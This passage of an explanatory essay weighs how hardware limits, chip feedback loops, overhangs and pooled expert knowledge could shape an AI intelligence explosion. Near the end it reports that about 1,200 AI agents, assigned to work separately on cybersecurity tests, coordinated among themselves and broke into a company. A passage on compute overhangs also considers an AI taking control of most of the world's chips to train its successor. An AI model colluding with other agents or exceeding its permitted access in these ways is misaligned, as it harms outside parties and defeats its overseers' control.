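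Reversible logic wouldn't make the ultimate laptop practical either. Lloyd calculates that the laptop could make at most about one error in ten billion operations without overheating. Even then, removing the errors would require about 4 × 10^26 watts, as much as the Sun produces, and the laptop would use up the energy equivalent of its own mass in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd concludes that a computer would have to run well below the maximum speed.

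A conventional computer drawing 2.3 kilowatts, as a Rubin chip does, could erase at most 8 × 10^23 bits per second. Bremermann's speed limit for a kilogram of matter is more than 10^26 times higher. An AI developer with a fixed supply of electricity would reach the heat limit so much earlier that the speed limit makes no practical difference. FLOP per joule is therefore the useful measure of progress towards the limits.

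### Comparison with the brain

A person's lifetime learning takes an estimated 10^24 FLOP, or roughly 10^15 FLOP per second over thirty years (about 10^9 seconds). The brain uses about 20 watts, so its efficiency is about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J. By these estimates, the brain is about seven times as efficient as a Rubin chip working with 8-bit numbers, but about 600,000 times below the Landauer ceiling.

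However, the rate for the brain is very uncertain. If it were 100 times higher, the brain would be more than 600 times as efficient as the chip. If it were 100 times lower, the chip would be about 15 times as efficient as the brain. In either case, the brain would be far below the physical limit, so hardware that matched its efficiency could still be much improved.

On the central estimate, one Rubin chip does about 17 times as many operations per second as a brain, and could perform 10^24 FLOP in less than two years. Yet nobody knows how to train a system on one chip for two years and end up with the abilities of an educated adult. Sandberg points out that brains use slow components but run a great many of them at once. The brain's advantage is probably a better way of learning, which more efficient hardware wouldn't supply.

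### Operations and intelligence

There is no accepted way to convert a four-million-fold gain in efficiency into a gain in intelligence, and the two would not be proportional. For a rough comparison, the projection of 10^29 FLOP for GPT-6 implies that training computation grew about 5,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4. A four-million-fold gain would allow nearly two more steps of that size without any increase in electricity. But better algorithms and data also contributed to the progress between those models, and later steps may improve ability less.

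The number of operations also leaves out the time needed to move information. Lloyd considers a computer that stores 10^23 bits, about one per atom in a few grams of matter. If it could read only 10^12 bits per second, reading its whole memory once would take thousands of years. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a component that switched 10^15 times a second could switch more than 300,000 times while a signal crossed ten centimetres. As components get faster, the computer has to do more of its work in parallel, which suits some problems much better than others.

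Bremermann used his limit to argue that speed alone would not produce intelligent machines. He calculated that a computer as large as the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process no more than about 10^93 bits. Chess has about 10^120 possible move sequences, so even that computer could not check them all. A picture of 100 × 100 black or white squares has about 10^3000 possible patterns. He concluded that faster computers would not solve the problems researchers then had with pattern recognition and theorem proving.

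Bremermann was right that nobody could solve problems like chess and image recognition by trying every possibility. But chess programs now beat the best human players by examining a tiny fraction of the possible moves, and image-recognition programs learn which features of a picture matter without listing the alternatives. Both needed much faster computers than he had, though they use far less computation than his limit allows.

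## Could hardware improve fast enough to cause a jump?

According to Epoch AI, the leading AI chips become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, closing the four-million-fold gap between today's chips and the Landauer limit would take about 45 years. Hardware can cause a jump only if AI makes chips improve much faster than this, or if a large stock of existing chips suddenly becomes more useful.

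### Solomonoff's infinity point

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning, presented an early mathematical model of AI that speeds up its own hardware. The computing power that a dollar buys was then doubling about every four years, and he assumed that it improves at a rate proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the doubling time falls from four years to two. The same money then buys more artificial scientists, who shorten the doubling time again.

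Growth of the community: dc/dt = R × x

Growth of computing power per dollar: d(ln x)/dt = A × c

c is the size of the community of human and artificial scientists, and x is computing power per dollar. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on artificial scientists, and R = 1 means that a year's budget would buy, at the starting price, as many artificial scientists as there are human ones. A is 0.173, so x doubles every four years if c stays at 1.

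For any positive R, the community becomes infinitely large on a definite date. Solomonoff calculated that this takes about 4.6 years if R is 1, 11 years if it is 0.1, and 21.5 years if it is 0.01, so cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long. He guessed that by 2025, enough hardware to match ten thousand human brains would cost 100 million dollars. Spending 10 million dollars a year from then on would put the infinity point in about 2036.

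Solomonoff predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold. He did not expect an actual infinity, and wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He also pointed out that computing had become cheaper through radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and that nobody could be sure of the next ones.

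Even a hundredfold increase is hard to believe on this timetable. In the 2036 example, the community is 16 times its original size about nine months before the infinity point, and computing power per dollar is doubling every three months. About seven months later, the community is 100 times its original size, and computing power per dollar is doubling every two weeks. The equations allow this because every improvement lowers the price of computing as soon as somebody thinks of it. In practice, engineers have to test a design, change the factory equipment and manufacture the chips, and faster thinking shortens only part of that work.

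Any fixed delay of this kind removes the infinity from the equations, as Ord's generation time does for software, and hardware delays are longer.

### Design, equipment and factories

Forethought distinguishes two feedback loops in hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research at companies such as NVIDIA (chip design), TSMC (manufacturing) and ASML (the machines that print chips), so the same number of factories produces better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories, and eventually also mine the materials and make the equipment. The delays below are Forethought's rough estimates.

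| Improvement | What has to happen before AI benefits | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Train a new model | About 3 months |
| Chip design | Print a stock of new chips | Many months |
| Chipmaking equipment | Build and install the machines, then print the chips | Months longer than for a new design |
| More factories | Build the factories, then print the chips | Years |

Better chips also take time to make a difference because they join a stock of older ones, whereas a better algorithm can run on the entire stock at once. Suppose factories produce half as many chips each year as companies already have. If new chips become twice as fast, total computing power after a year is only a third higher than with the old design.

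Low returns to research are probably not the main obstacle. Forethought estimates that each doubling of all inputs to hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. If r = 5 in the formula for software, each doubling would take 57 percent as long as the one before. If the first took two years, the fifth would take about 11 weeks, less time than it takes to print the chips. The true value of r for AI researchers is probably lower, since the historical inputs include laboratories and equipment as well as people, and gains should become harder as chips approach their limits.

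Forethought still thinks the hardware loops are more likely than the software loop to produce accelerating progress. It gives very rough odds of 50 percent for software alone, 65 percent for chip technology alone and 80 percent for chip production alone, if regulation or conflict doesn't interfere. Chip production has the longest delays, but it gets the highest odds because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, as long as materials don't run short.

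AI will probably automate chip research later than software research. Individual specialists hold much of the knowledge about chips and pass it on to apprentices. These specialists don't work at AI companies, so AI developers have little data to train on. Testing an idea for a chip also usually requires a physical experiment, whereas an AI can test a change to a program by running it.

These delays could shrink. In Forethought's fastest scenario, a software explosion worth six orders of magnitude or more takes a few months and produces AI that can redesign factories and build them quickly. Forethought points out that fruit flies, including their brains, can double in number within days, so making computing devices doesn't always have to take years. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software as a chip can, and nobody knows how to build anything similar. In this scenario, software has already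 caused the jump before hardware speeds up.

Chip production could eventually grow by several orders of magnitude. Davidson and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity. That share could rise about 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these would allow 300,000-fold growth, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's energy from space would add another nine orders of magnitude. But 300,000-fold growth takes 18 doublings, which would take 18 years even if people and robots could double the number of chips and power stations every year.

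### How much better conventional chips can get

Epoch AI estimates that chips of the present kind could become about 200 times as efficient, which would take about 16 years at an improvement rate of 40 percent a year. If AI sped up this research tenfold, the whole gain could arrive in about 19 months, which would be a sudden jump. But factories would have to put 16 years' worth of improvements into production in that time. A company could skip some intermediate chips, but it would then have to make a much less familiar design work.

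Tim Dettmers, who studies efficient AI at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks there is much less left to gain. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that the performance of AI chips per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have relied on one-time changes, such as faster memory, special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, and numbers stored in fewer bits. He expects better ways of connecting chips within a data centre to run out in 2026 or 2027.

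His physical argument is that memory limits chips. A chip has to move numbers to the circuits that calculate with them. Smaller transistors make calculation more efficient, but they improve the movement of numbers much less, so memory now takes up most of the chip. A manufacturer could easily add more calculating circuits, but those circuits would sit idle waiting for data.

NVIDIA's figures partly support Dettmers, since most of Rubin's gain in efficiency over the H100 comes from using numbers with fewer bits. But this doesn't show that progress has ended, and he gives no calculation that rules out Epoch AI's factor of 200. He also wrote in December 2025 that AI had one or perhaps two years of scaling left. That deadline hasn't passed, but METR's investigation at Anthropic in autumn 2026 found no evidence that a shortage of computation would stop progress in the following year.

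Dan Fu, a computer scientist at Together AI, replied to arguments like this a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his view that developers greatly underuse the chips they have, and that designing software and hardware together could improve performance about tenfold. The company sells computing services for AI, so it has an interest in this conclusion. If Fu is right, some of the gain could come quickly, because programmers can improve the software on existing chips without waiting for new ones to be made.

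### Reversible and brain-inspired chips

Going much beyond a factor of 200 would require a different kind of device. Reversible chips, which avoid erasing information, could in principle go furthest. In a 2023 discussion under the essay *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the AI researcher Jacob Cannell described the field as roughly one researcher, Michael Frank, and some graduate students. He added that engineers don't agree that such computers would ever be practical.

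Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, doubt that reversible computers could run fast enough for AI. They are more hopeful about optical technology but expect it to improve the movement of data, not the calculation itself.

Other researchers want to imitate the brain. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, a perspective article from February 2026, notes that the brain uses less than a millionth of the power of the largest supercomputer. But supercomputers also do more operations per second. Frontier, for example, does about 1,700 times as many as the central estimate for the brain. A chip as efficient as the brain would therefore use about 1/600 as much energy per operation as Frontier, and about a seventh as much as a Rubin chip working with 8-bit numbers.

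Developers still train and run all the leading AI models on conventional chips. A laboratory breakthrough could suddenly change expectations, but companies would then have to learn to mass-produce the new device and rewrite their software for it. Unconventional chips are therefore unlikely to cause a sudden jump, even if they eventually allow the largest gains.

### Energy as an obstacle to superintelligence

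Stiefel and Coggan argue that current hardware uses far too much energy for superintelligence to be possible at all. They calculate the power it would need with what they call the Erasi equation:

Power needed = power of one brain × f × G × s

The factor f is how many times as much energy a computer uses as a brain for the same work. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the system has to match, and s is how far it has to surpass them. The estimate uses 12 watts for the brain, 2.7 × 10^13 for f, 8 billion for G and 3 for s. The value of s is based on the human brain being about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. Multiplying the four values gives 7.8 × 10^24 watts. Surpassing a single person by the same factor would still take 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

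Nearly everything depends on f. The paper derives it from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse's brain in biological detail. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons took more than eight hours and drew about 270 kilowatts. The paper scales this up to a human brain and corrects for the slow speed. Its own power figures give a value for f about a quarter as large as the one it uses, but this makes little difference to the argument.

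The main problem is that f measures the computation needed to simulate a brain's biology, which an AI doesn't have to do to be intelligent. Stiefel and Coggan reply that any system as intelligent as a brain must carry out an equally complex computation, and that clever programming can't get around this. They accept that a less detailed imitation might need 1,000 times less computation, but they offer no evidence that the reduction couldn't be much larger.

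If f were 7, as the comparison with a Rubin chip suggests, surpassing one person threefold would take about 250 watts. Surpassing all of humanity threefold would take about 2 × 10^12 watts, which is still more than the United States can generate. So energy could limit how much an AI system can do in total, but it doesn't rule out a system much more intelligent than any person.

### Cannell on the brain's efficiency

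Cannell makes a more careful argument in *Brain Efficiency*. If the brain were a million times less efficient than the best practical computer, hardware could keep improving a millionfold after AI reached human level. Cannell thinks this might take two decades at the usual pace, but that an intelligence explosion could make it much faster. If the brain is close to the practical limit, engineers will have used up most of the possible gains by the time they match it, and the takeoff will be slower.

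He believes the brain is close to the limit. He argues that a reliable computer needs about 50 times the Landauer limit to erase each bit. Wires also lose energy when they carry signals, and the brain, like a chip, is mostly wiring. He estimates that the AI chips of 2021 were already within a factor of 10 to 100 of what conventional hardware could achieve, which leaves less room for improvement than Epoch AI's factor of 200.

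*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues that these are engineering limits. A computer needs more energy to hold a bit reliably, but it could recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. The essay calculates that multiplying two 8-bit numbers requires less than 0.32 electronvolts of energy, while Cannell's figure for the brain's method is about 6,000. Cannell accepted that he should have said "limits for conventional computation". That narrower claim still matters for the next few years, because companies can build only conventional chips in large numbers.

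Even with a limit on the energy per operation, better algorithms could still reduce the number of operations a task needs. If a new algorithm learns a skill with 10^22 operations instead of 10^24, it uses a hundredth of the energy on the same chip. A reader of *Brain Efficiency* made a similar objection and expected AI to need algorithms as capable as the brain's before hardware as efficient as the brain.

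In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell also argues that a far better algorithm is unlikely to exist within easy reach. He writes that evolution tried out neural circuits for hundreds of millions of years and kept arriving at similar designs, which AI researchers have since rediscovered. He rightly calls this argument "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware. Software has improved more than a thousandfold since 2012, though most of that may have been catching up with the brain.

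Cannell expects AI to surpass human level. He predicts mostly smooth progress that would transform the world by the middle of the century, but he disputes the idea that a single system could become vastly superhuman within hours or days.

### When existing chips suddenly do more

Hardware could contribute to a jump most quickly through chips that are already installed. If a developer finds an algorithm that runs an expert-level AI with a hundredth of the computation, the developer's existing data centres can run a hundred times as many copies as soon as the new system is ready. This is a hardware overhang, even though the chips were not idle before. Grace's objection to overhangs doesn't apply to this case, because the developer only has to move the chips from less valuable work.

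The number of copies depends on how many chips each one needs. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips can do about 7 × 10^20 operations a second. If an AI needed 10^15 a second, the central estimate for the brain, the data centre could run 700,000 copies. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* considers the possibility that each copy needs 10,000 high-end chips, in which case the same data centre could run four.

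Memory is also a limit. Cannell estimated that one chip from 2021 was fast enough to run a network the size of a brain but had less than a thousandth of the necessary memory. About 1,000 chips together could store the network, and they could then run about 1,000 copies of it at once. Running the first copy would be expensive, but the others would add little cost, which favours companies that already own large data centres.

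Cannell also calculated how quickly an AI could use existing chips to train its successor. In 2023 he estimated that the world had under a million high-end AI chips, with a combined output of about 10^26 FLOP a day. If a successor needs ten times as much computation as the first human-level system, and that first system took 10^26 FLOP to train, training the successor would take ten days on all the world's chips. If the first system took only 10^24 FLOP, training the successor would take about two and a half hours.

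Cannell thought this unlikely, since an AI would need control of most of those chips and a way to train efficiently across data centres worldwide. Without that, training would take 10 to 100 times as long. But hardware has since improved. At its peak rate, the single Rubin data centre could do 6 × 10^25 FLOP a day, more than half of what he calculated for the whole world. An AI company might now do within its own buildings much of what he thought would require controlling chips around the world.

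An overhang doesn't cause a sudden improvement by itself. If software efficiency doubles every eight months, so does the number of copies that existing chips can run. But if a new algorithm makes the software a hundred times more efficient in one step, the workforce those chips can run becomes a hundred times larger without any wait for factories to make more.

### Why speed is worth more than copies

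A developer could also use the extra computation to run each copy faster. Many copies help only with work that they can divide among themselves. Amdahl's law, which *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* applies to AI, describes the limit:

Speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 - s) / N)

N is the number of workers, and s is the share of the work that must be done in sequence. If a tenth of a research project is steps that each depend on the one before, a thousand copies of an AI finish it only about ten times as fast as one copy. A single AI that thinks a hundred times as fast also speeds up the sequential steps, so it could finish the thinking in a hundredth of the time.

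Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, while a chip can perform about a billion steps one after another in that time. Yudkowsky argues that a system this fast could be intelligent with fewer total operations than a brain. Cannell replies that a program which does only one thing at a time wastes almost all of a chip's roughly 100 billion transistors. Today's AI succeeded because of chips that do many calculations at once, which supports Cannell, but Yudkowsky's argument requires only that some important tasks benefit from longer sequences of steps.

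Faster machines also need more power. Cannell calculates that a machine with the brain's design and efficiency would use about 10 watts at the brain's speed, 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed, and 10 megawatts at a million times. A 100-megawatt data centre could therefore run ten million such minds at normal speed or ten at a million times normal speed. In real chips, a higher switching rate usually also requires a higher voltage, so each operation uses more energy, and the memory may not deliver data fast enough. A million-fold speed-up is therefore unlikely, but a much smaller one would still matter.

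Even a very fast mind has to wait for physical work. Suppose people take nine months to design a new chip and three months to manufacture it. An AI that thinks a hundred times as fast would finish the design in less than three days, but manufacturing would still take three months, so the whole project would be only about four times as fast.

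## What would one system gain by combining the knowledge of all experts?

Combining expert knowledge would expand the information a system can draw on, while better algorithms and faster chips improve how well or how quickly it reasons. Nobody can learn more than a small part of science, so a single system with the knowledge of every specialist might find things that no person or team would. Today's language models are already trained on much of what people have written, so most of the remaining gain would have to come from putting that knowledge together.

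### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, the economist Jones (2008) argues that people specialize because, as knowledge grows, they have more to learn before they can add to it. New researchers can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or they can learn a narrower field and rely on colleagues for the rest.

One of Jones's examples is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and worked on it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. According to a history Jones quotes, the engineer Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

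Jones looked for the same pattern in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about eight months per decade, and the chance that a lone inventor would change fields between patents fell by about 6 percent per decade. He also estimated how much earlier knowledge each patent depended on by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them had larger teams, and their inventors changed fields less often.

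But inventors in fields with a lot to learn did not start later. In 31 of 36 fields, the average age at the first patent was about 29. Jones explains this with a model in which people choose the field that pays best for the education it requires. Nobody will study much longer for the same income, so people in difficult fields learn a smaller share of them instead:

Cost of education = (b × D)^ε

D is the amount of basic knowledge in a field, b is the share of it that a person learns, and ε is a positive constant. If everyone accepts the same cost, doubling D halves b. In the model, a person also has ideas at a rate proportional to b^β, where β is positive, so broader knowledge brings more ideas.

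As a rough estimate, if a researcher knows 1 percent of a field and a machine knows all of it, the machine should have ideas 100^β times as often, other things being equal. That is 100 times as often if β is 1, ten times if it is 0.5, and only 1.6 times if it is 0.1. The argument requires only that β be positive, so it supports a gain but gives little indication of its size. Human teams already capture some of this gain, but in the model they mainly help carry out ideas, which still occur to individuals.

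The Effective Altruism Forum post *against the burden of knowledge* criticizes the theory and suggests other reasons why more research might not produce faster growth. New ideas may face more obstacles before they become products, or scientific institutions may waste the extra money. A machine that knew everything would not remove either problem. But neither explains why inventors change fields less often than they used to, so specialization is probably at least part of the cause.

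### Two literatures that nobody had joined

Specialization can also leave the findings needed for a discovery split between fields. In the mid-1980s, about 1,000 medical articles dealt with fish oil in the diet. Some reported that it makes blood less viscous, platelets less likely to clump together, and blood vessels less reactive. About 2,000 other articles discussed the same three properties in connection with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes contract too strongly in the cold. The two groups of researchers hardly ever cited each other.

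Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, happened to notice the connection and proposed in 1986 that fish oil might help Raynaud patients. He reasoned that if A affects B, and B affects C, then A may affect C. Swanson (1989) reported in a letter to a journal, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, that doctors at Albany Medical College had since run a controlled trial with 32 patients. They concluded that fish oil may help patients tolerate cold and delay the spasms. The trial was too small to settle the matter, but Swanson had produced a testable medical idea purely by reading.

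Nobody knows how many such connections remain. If science consisted of 1,000 narrow fields, there would be about 500,000 pairs, and no researcher would know both fields in most pairs. If one pair in a thousand contained a link as good as Swanson's, a machine that checked them all would find 500 links, each of which would need its own trial. These numbers are invented, but the number of pairs does grow with the square of the number of fields.

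### Reading, copying and distilling

A developer can combine the knowledge of many experts in one system in several ways. The simplest is to train it on the written record. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need about 270,000 years to read that much text.

This part of the gain has therefore mostly arrived, gradually, as each generation of models was trained on more text. It may also be running out. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 there will be too little new internet text to keep AI improving even at today's pace. They also say that human experts may struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them.

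Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has often described another advantage of digital minds, which is that they can share what they learn directly. A person has to put what she has learned into sentences, which Hinton estimates carry about 100 bits each, and her listener has to interpret them. Identical copies of a neural network can each study different material and then average the changes to their parameters, so that every copy benefits from what all of them studied. Human brains can't do this, because no two have the same wiring.

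DeepSeek's largest V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters. An update to all of them at eight bits each would contain about 1.3 × 10^13 bits, as many as 130 billion sentences. The copies learn far less than that, since many of the changes are tiny or redundant, but an update can still carry much more information than speech.

When developers train a model, thousands of chips already process different text and pool their updates. It would be a bigger change if copies of the model could also share what they learned at work, so that a system helping in 1,000 laboratories had the experience of all of them. Companies usually keep a model's parameters fixed while customers use it, partly because new training can damage old abilities and partly because customers want their data kept private. If a developer solved those problems, its system could quickly acquire practical knowledge that no book contains.

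A developer can also train several specialist models and combine them by distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of others. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate model for each of several areas, including mathematics, coding and following instructions. DeepSeek trained each one first on good examples from its area and then with reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to match these specialists.

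The student writes its own answers, and at every step the training compares its probabilities for the next token with a teacher's. This lets the student learn from the mistakes it actually makes, which it might never see if it only copied finished answers. The training tries to reduce a measure of disagreement:

Disagreement = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to a token, and q is the probability that the teacher assigns to it. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the teacher assigns 99 percent to the right one. If the student assigns 50 percent to each, the disagreement is 1.61. It falls to 0.14 when the student assigns 90 percent to the right token, and to zero when the student also assigns it 99 percent.

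According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek used more than ten teacher models. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, used a similar method. Its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists teachers for search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety.

These teachers differ from human specialists, who have spent years learning different things. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), for example, all the specialists come from the same base model, and each is best in its own area but behind the others elsewhere. Distillation lets a developer combine most of the specialists' skills in one model. That could make a new release better at ten things at once, though anyone with access to the ten specialists could already have used them separately.

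Distillation gathers the teachers' abilities in one student but doesn't directly train the student to combine them. A teacher can only demonstrate what it can do itself, so a problem that needs both mathematics and biology may have no suitable teacher. The student might still learn to use its skills together. According to the survey, developers also have to decide which teacher is relevant, how much weight to give it, and what to do when teachers conflict.

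The term "mixture of experts" can be confusing here. It refers to a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek's largest V4 model uses 49 billion at a time, or about 3 percent of the total. The "experts" are parts of the network that develop during training, and none has to correspond to a subject such as chemistry or law. This design reduces the computation needed to run a large model and is unrelated to how many human experts' knowledge the model contains.

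### One mind or a society

Knowledge can also stay spread among a team of AI agents with different roles. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) think that the next large gain will come from such teams, and that the idea of one enormous mind is almost certainly wrong. All three belong to a research group at Google, and Evans and Bratton also hold university posts.

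In their account, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of groups rather than better individual brains. Language let knowledge accumulate over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let people coordinate over longer periods. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not need to understand what the system did for the whole economy. They expect billions of people and AI agents to form groups of this kind, in which agents copy themselves, divide up a task and merge the results.

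One study found that individual reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, write out something like a debate, in which different points of view question and correct each other. Strengthening this tendency made the models more accurate on hard problems. The tendency grew when developers rewarded the models only for correct answers, without training them to debate.

But that debate takes place within one model with one set of parameters, so it is just as good evidence that a single system can do the work of a committee. Whether a system counts as one mind or a society then depends partly on where one draws the boundary, as it does with Bostrom's collective superintelligence. A society of agents wouldn't necessarily develop slowly either, because a company can start another thousand agents as soon as it has the chips, while human societies need decades to educate their members.

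### When teams of agents help

If intelligence came mainly from groups, adding agents should usually help. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the best of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations. In the first kind of team, the agents worked independently and the system collected their answers. In the second, a coordinator assigned the work and checked it. In the third, the agents debated as equals, and the fourth combined a coordinator with direct discussion. Teams and single agents had the same total token budget.

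The table shows how the best and worst kinds of team did on each set of tasks. The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so a rise from 35 to 63 percent counts as an increase of about 80 percent.

| Tasks | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | -35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | -11% |
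| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | -19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | -2% | -15% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 57% | -39% | -70% |

On average, teams did 0.3 percent worse than one agent. They were most useful in financial analysis, where one agent could read the news, another could study company filings, a third could look at operations, and a coordinator could put the findings together. In the crafting game, each step depended on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object in three turns. The teams divided this work anyway and used much of their budget on messages.

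Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. They consider this their most robust result, but their own checks make it look weaker. The statistical term for this effect was no longer significant when they accounted for the data coming from only six sets of tasks. The term that remained significant shows only that teams do better on tasks that single agents also do well. The 45 percent rule was right in 15 of 16 cases on the software and command-line tasks, so it may still be a useful rule of thumb.

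Larger teams of agents need much more coordination. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows roughly with the number of agents to the power of 1.7, so doubling the team more than triples the turns. Under a fixed budget, they think each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team exceeds three or four agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a somewhat higher number for building web applications, where tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose after that. This measures token use, not the quality of the result.

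Neither study rules out that much larger teams could work well. Kim and colleagues gave each team an average of only 4,800 tokens per task, about a hundredth of what models now produce in a long research task. A company with plenty of chips could let each agent think for as long as it needed. Chan and colleagues report that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work separately on cybersecurity tests, coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Large groups of agents can evidently work together without anyone organizing them, though nobody has shown that this group did better than a dozen agents would have.

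The experiments are also a poor test of combined expertise, because most of the teams consisted of copies of one model with different instructions. Telling one copy to act as a lawyer and another as an accountant doesn't give either knowledge that the other lacks. Kim and colleagues tested 13 teams that mixed models. Those with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, while those that debated as equals scored 2 points higher. But even these models were trained on much of the same text. Human specialists form teams because no one person can learn everything, a limit that mostly doesn't apply to AI agents.

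### Discoveries so far

Humanity's Last Exam, a test published by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in January 2025, roughly measures how much expert knowledge a single system has. Specialists wrote its 2,500 questions, which cover more than a hundred subjects. The leading models answered fewer than 10 percent correctly at release. That November, Google reported 37.5 percent for Gemini 3 Pro without tools. Hardly anyone could do as well across so many subjects. But most questions each require knowledge of only one specialty, so a high score doesn't show that a system can connect what experts in different fields know.

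Mathematics offers better evidence of new results. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) mentions a new result about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem.

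If a Lean proof passes, the stated theorem follows from its assumptions. Mathematicians still have to decide whether the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and whether the result is new and interesting, so the 722 manuscripts can't yet be counted as 722 discoveries. It also isn't clear how many of the results came from joining distant fields rather than from long, careful work within one.

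Even so, combined knowledge should produce results first in mathematics. Mathematicians write down most of what they know, and a system can test an idea by trying to prove it, without a laboratory. If many of the manuscripts turn out to be correct, they will show that one system can contribute to many specialties at once.

The evidence from biology is more disputed. Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had contributed to the discovery of an enzyme system (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026) then reported that researchers in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and say they had shared their findings with Claude. If they are right, some of the crucial knowledge came from specialists already working on the problem. Claude may still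 have added something important, but the case can't show that a model found the system by combining what it had read.

### Why wide knowledge produced so few connections

Language models were trained on the medical literature years ago, but for a long time they produced very few links like Swanson's, though his method might have led someone to expect many more. Several explanations are plausible, and they have different implications for how suddenly this could change.

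Training on text rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, so it teaches the model connections that people have already made. Reinforcement learning can reward new answers, but it is harder to use in fields such as biology, where checking an answer is slow and expensive.

A model can also store two facts without ever combining them. A question about Raynaud's syndrome mostly brings up what doctors have written about it. Swanson himself found the link to fish oil by chance. To find it, a model has to draw on information about fish oil at the same time, and nothing in the question suggests that.

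Longer working memory should help with this. DeepSeek's V4 models can take in a million tokens at once, or about 750,000 words. That is just about enough for 250-word summaries of all 3,000 articles on Raynaud's syndrome and fish oil. A developer could run the same search on other pairs of fields, and could afford to search more of them as models become cheaper. Bringing the right two subjects together would no longer depend on luck, although the system might still miss the connection between them.

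Judging which connections are worth pursuing is much harder. Thousands of foods and drugs affect the blood, and thousands of conditions involve it, so a system could propose millions of links of the same form as Swanson's. Nearly all would be wrong or useless. Experienced researchers reject most ideas without testing them, and they learned to do this partly by seeing other ideas fail. Journals seldom publish failures, so the written record contains far fewer of them than researchers have seen.

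Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI can sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. Those ideas were in AI research, where results come quickly. If the skill carries over to medicine or materials science, the number of useful connections could rise fast, because the papers have already been published and many people would be running the same models. But if every field needs its own long record of successes and failures, the gain will come one field at a time.

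### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Some expert knowledge is tacit, which means people can use it but have trouble putting it into words. A surgeon may feel how hard to pull on a thread, and a chemist may recognize from experience that a reaction is going wrong. Faggin's knowledge of how to make the first microprocessor was not written down. A system that has read everything can still lack the knowledge it needs for the next step, just as Hoff and Mazor lacked Faggin's.

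Tacit knowledge would delay the gain more than it would limit it. An AI can acquire some of this knowledge by watching recordings, working alongside specialists or practising with robots. That would take time, but perhaps only once. Jones emphasizes that knowledge is hard to transfer between people, so every generation has to learn it again. But once an AI system had learned a skill in one laboratory, a company could copy the system to every other laboratory with suitable equipment.

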